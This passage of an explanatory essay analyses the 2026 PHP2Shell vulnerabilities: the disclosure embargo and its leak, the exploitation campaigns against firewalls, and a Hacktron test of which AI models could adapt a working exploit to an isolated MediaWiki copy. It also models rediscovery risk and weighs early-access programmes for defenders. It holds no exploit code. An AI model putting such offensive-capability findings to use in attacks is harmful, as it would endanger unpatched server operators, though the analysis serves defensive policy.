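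Suppliers disagreed about whether to protect their customers early. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, said its defences went live about nine hours before the disclosure. Fastly, which sells similar protection, criticised an unnamed vendor for doing this. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that attackers can infer the vulnerability by testing which requests a new filter blocks. That danger is real, but the numbers and the video were already out by then, so delaying the defences would have protected less than usual.

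Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing the Guardian, reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions. But the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack when WIRED reported on 24 October. Six days later, on 30 October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, had been compromised.

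The number of attempted attacks was a poor measure of danger. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and roughly a third were labelled as defensive checks. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the exploits in circulation had been generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. An attacker had to adapt a working exploit to how each server's copy of PHP was built, which was hard to determine from outside.

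In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron describes giving five AI models a working exploit and asking them to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. This 2026 experiment resembles the GPT-4 test, but the models received much more help and faced a harder target. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 got the exploit to work locally but not against the remote target, even after more than 20 hours. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first stage.

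Hacktron suggests that this gap helps explain why so few attacks succeeded, since the models that could adapt the exploit are monitored and harder for criminals to use. It also notes that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that hackers risk prison. Hacktron reports only one result per model on one target, so the test is better evidence that the strongest models could adapt the exploit than that open-weight models could not.

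Later findings were worse, at least for network equipment. CISA confirmed on 27 October that attackers were exploiting both vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that a suspected Chinese state group took control of 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the fix. The security company Dream discovered the campaign, and Unit 42 confirmed it. The group combined PHP2Shell with a second vulnerability, in Linux, and gained lasting access to a US government organisation's internal network.

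Firewalls suited the attackers because devices running the same version share the same software, so the group could study nine versions in advance and test its exploit in a laboratory. Even so, only about 10% of attempts succeeded, Dream told Cybernews (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). The attackers had set up tools to use DeepSeek and Kimi, and had installed Anthropic's Claude Code. Models that failed Hacktron's test unaided may therefore still help a skilled group, though Dream's evidence doesn't show how much of the exploit the models wrote.

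In another campaign, from 30 October, attackers targeted Check Point security gateways, mainly in Israel, and then destroyed data on victims' servers. Check Point had released a fix about a week earlier, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont also said a ransomware group was getting into organisations through Palo Alto Networks firewalls.

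About three weeks after the fix, ITPro still found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation, though it noted that earlier break-ins might yet come to light. Patching probably does not explain the low number, because more than half of some 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched in mid-November, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). That share may be too high, since version numbers did not reliably show whether a server had the fix. But if it is roughly right, most of the unpatched sites were safe because the attack was difficult. That protection will weaken if models available to criminals become able to do what Mythos 5.1 did in an afternoon.

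### The arithmetic of an embargo

An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the vulnerability before the fix is ready. If other finders appear at a constant rate r, the chance that at least one appears within time T is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−rT)

If the chance of rediscovery in a year is 17%, which falls within the wide range of the 2017 studies, then r = −ln(0.83), or 0.186 per year. A 90-day embargo lasts 0.247 years, so the chance of rediscovery during it is about 4.5%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, a figure chosen for illustration rather than measured.

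| Length of embargo | 17% yearly chance | Ten times that rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 1.5% | 14% |
| 45 days | 2.3% | 21% |
| 90 days | 4.5% | 37% |

A developer would have to shorten the embargo from 90 days to nine to keep the risk at 4.5%.

Not every second finder is an attacker. If a fraction q of finders would misuse the vulnerability, the chance that at least one such finder appears is 1 − e^(−qrT). With the tenfold rate and one hostile finder in five, the risk over 90 days falls from 37% to about 9%. The formula treats the rate as constant, but a new model can prompt many people to search the same code in the same week. The risk would then be low until the model's release and jump afterwards.

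Evidence from 2026 suggests that duplicate discoveries have become common for some targets. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the Linux vulnerability nine hours after Kim did. According to WIRED's account, as summarised by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI and the security company Wiz both found the PHP vulnerabilities with AI after Calif had. Some of the underlying problems had been known since 2024, but people had judged them too complex to exploit. Open-source maintainers have complained that different people using the same tools repeatedly report the same bugs.

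Calif and the two later finders made their discoveries within about 11 weeks of one another. If rediscoveries continued at a constant rate of two every 11 weeks, there would be a 90% chance of at least one within 90 days. PHP is an obvious target, and people write about duplicate discoveries when they are striking, so these cases can't be used to estimate the average rate for vulnerabilities in general.

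An attacker outside the embargo may also have found the PHP vulnerabilities or learned of them privately. Amazon's decoys recorded attempts to exploit them about four days before disclosure, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The CVE numbers had not yet begun to circulate. However, the attempts could have come from a researcher testing an exploit.

The PHP embargo failed because of leaks, which the formula does not include. If each of n people who know a secret has an independent chance p of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 18% for 20 people and 63% for 100. Warning more suppliers in advance lets more of them prepare, but makes a leak before they finish more likely.

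A short embargo can still be useful. Fastly is right that suppliers need time to prepare and test fixes, and the scramble over PHP happened because operators got almost no notice. The calculation applies most strongly to holding back a finished fix until an agreed date, because each extra day adds risk without improving the fix.

### Early access for defenders

Defenders can use the same tools, and sometimes they find a flaw before attackers exploit it. In 2025 Google had signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unknown vulnerability but could not identify it. Its AI agent Big Sleep then found the vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, as TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice* reports. The developers confirmed that only attackers had known of it before, so in this case rediscovery helped the defenders.

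If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, each side's chance of finding a given vulnerability first stays the same. Early access is meant to improve defenders' chances by giving them a stronger model before others can use it. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model has a 50% chance of finding any given vulnerability within a year. A six-month head start would let defenders find about 29% of vulnerabilities (1 − 0.5^0.5) before anyone else had the model. If the model's chance were 90%, they would find about 68%. A head start therefore helps defenders more when the model is stronger, but still leaves some vulnerabilities for attackers to find.

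Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, began in April 2026. The British government, Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Oracle reviewed it favourably within about a month, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. Praise from participants doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevented. In the PHP case, which is more concrete, OpenAI's programme helped Calif find two serious vulnerabilities and report them more than ten weeks before the first attempt Amazon is known to have recorded. Without OpenAI's programme, a criminal or a state might have found them first, though the programme also led to the embargo that leaked.

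AI may also help defenders rule out whole groups of bugs. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes work that Anthropic announced on 22 October, in which its researchers used formal verification to check more than 100 open-source libraries. This method proves mathematically that a program meets stated requirements, and it found bugs that years of ordinary testing had missed. A proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down, but it leaves no violations of those requirements for an attacker's agent to find.

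Flaws are now often found faster than they are fixed. Large organisations in Glasswing can check their findings before reporting them, while Risky Bulletin describes underfunded open-source maintainers who are being flooded with reports. On 19 November PHP's developers released fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, though all needed unusual settings to be exploitable. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security firm Depthfirst found one of the critical ones with AI. Each fix gives attackers' agents something new to study, and many servers will not yet have installed the previous one.

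Defenders keep their head start only as long as attackers lack comparable models. Stolen accounts and progress in open-weight models can both shorten it. A defender who finds a vulnerability during that time also has to get the fix installed before it ends. Check Point's customers had a fix available for about a week before the attacks on their gateways began, but those who had not installed it gained nothing from the early discovery.
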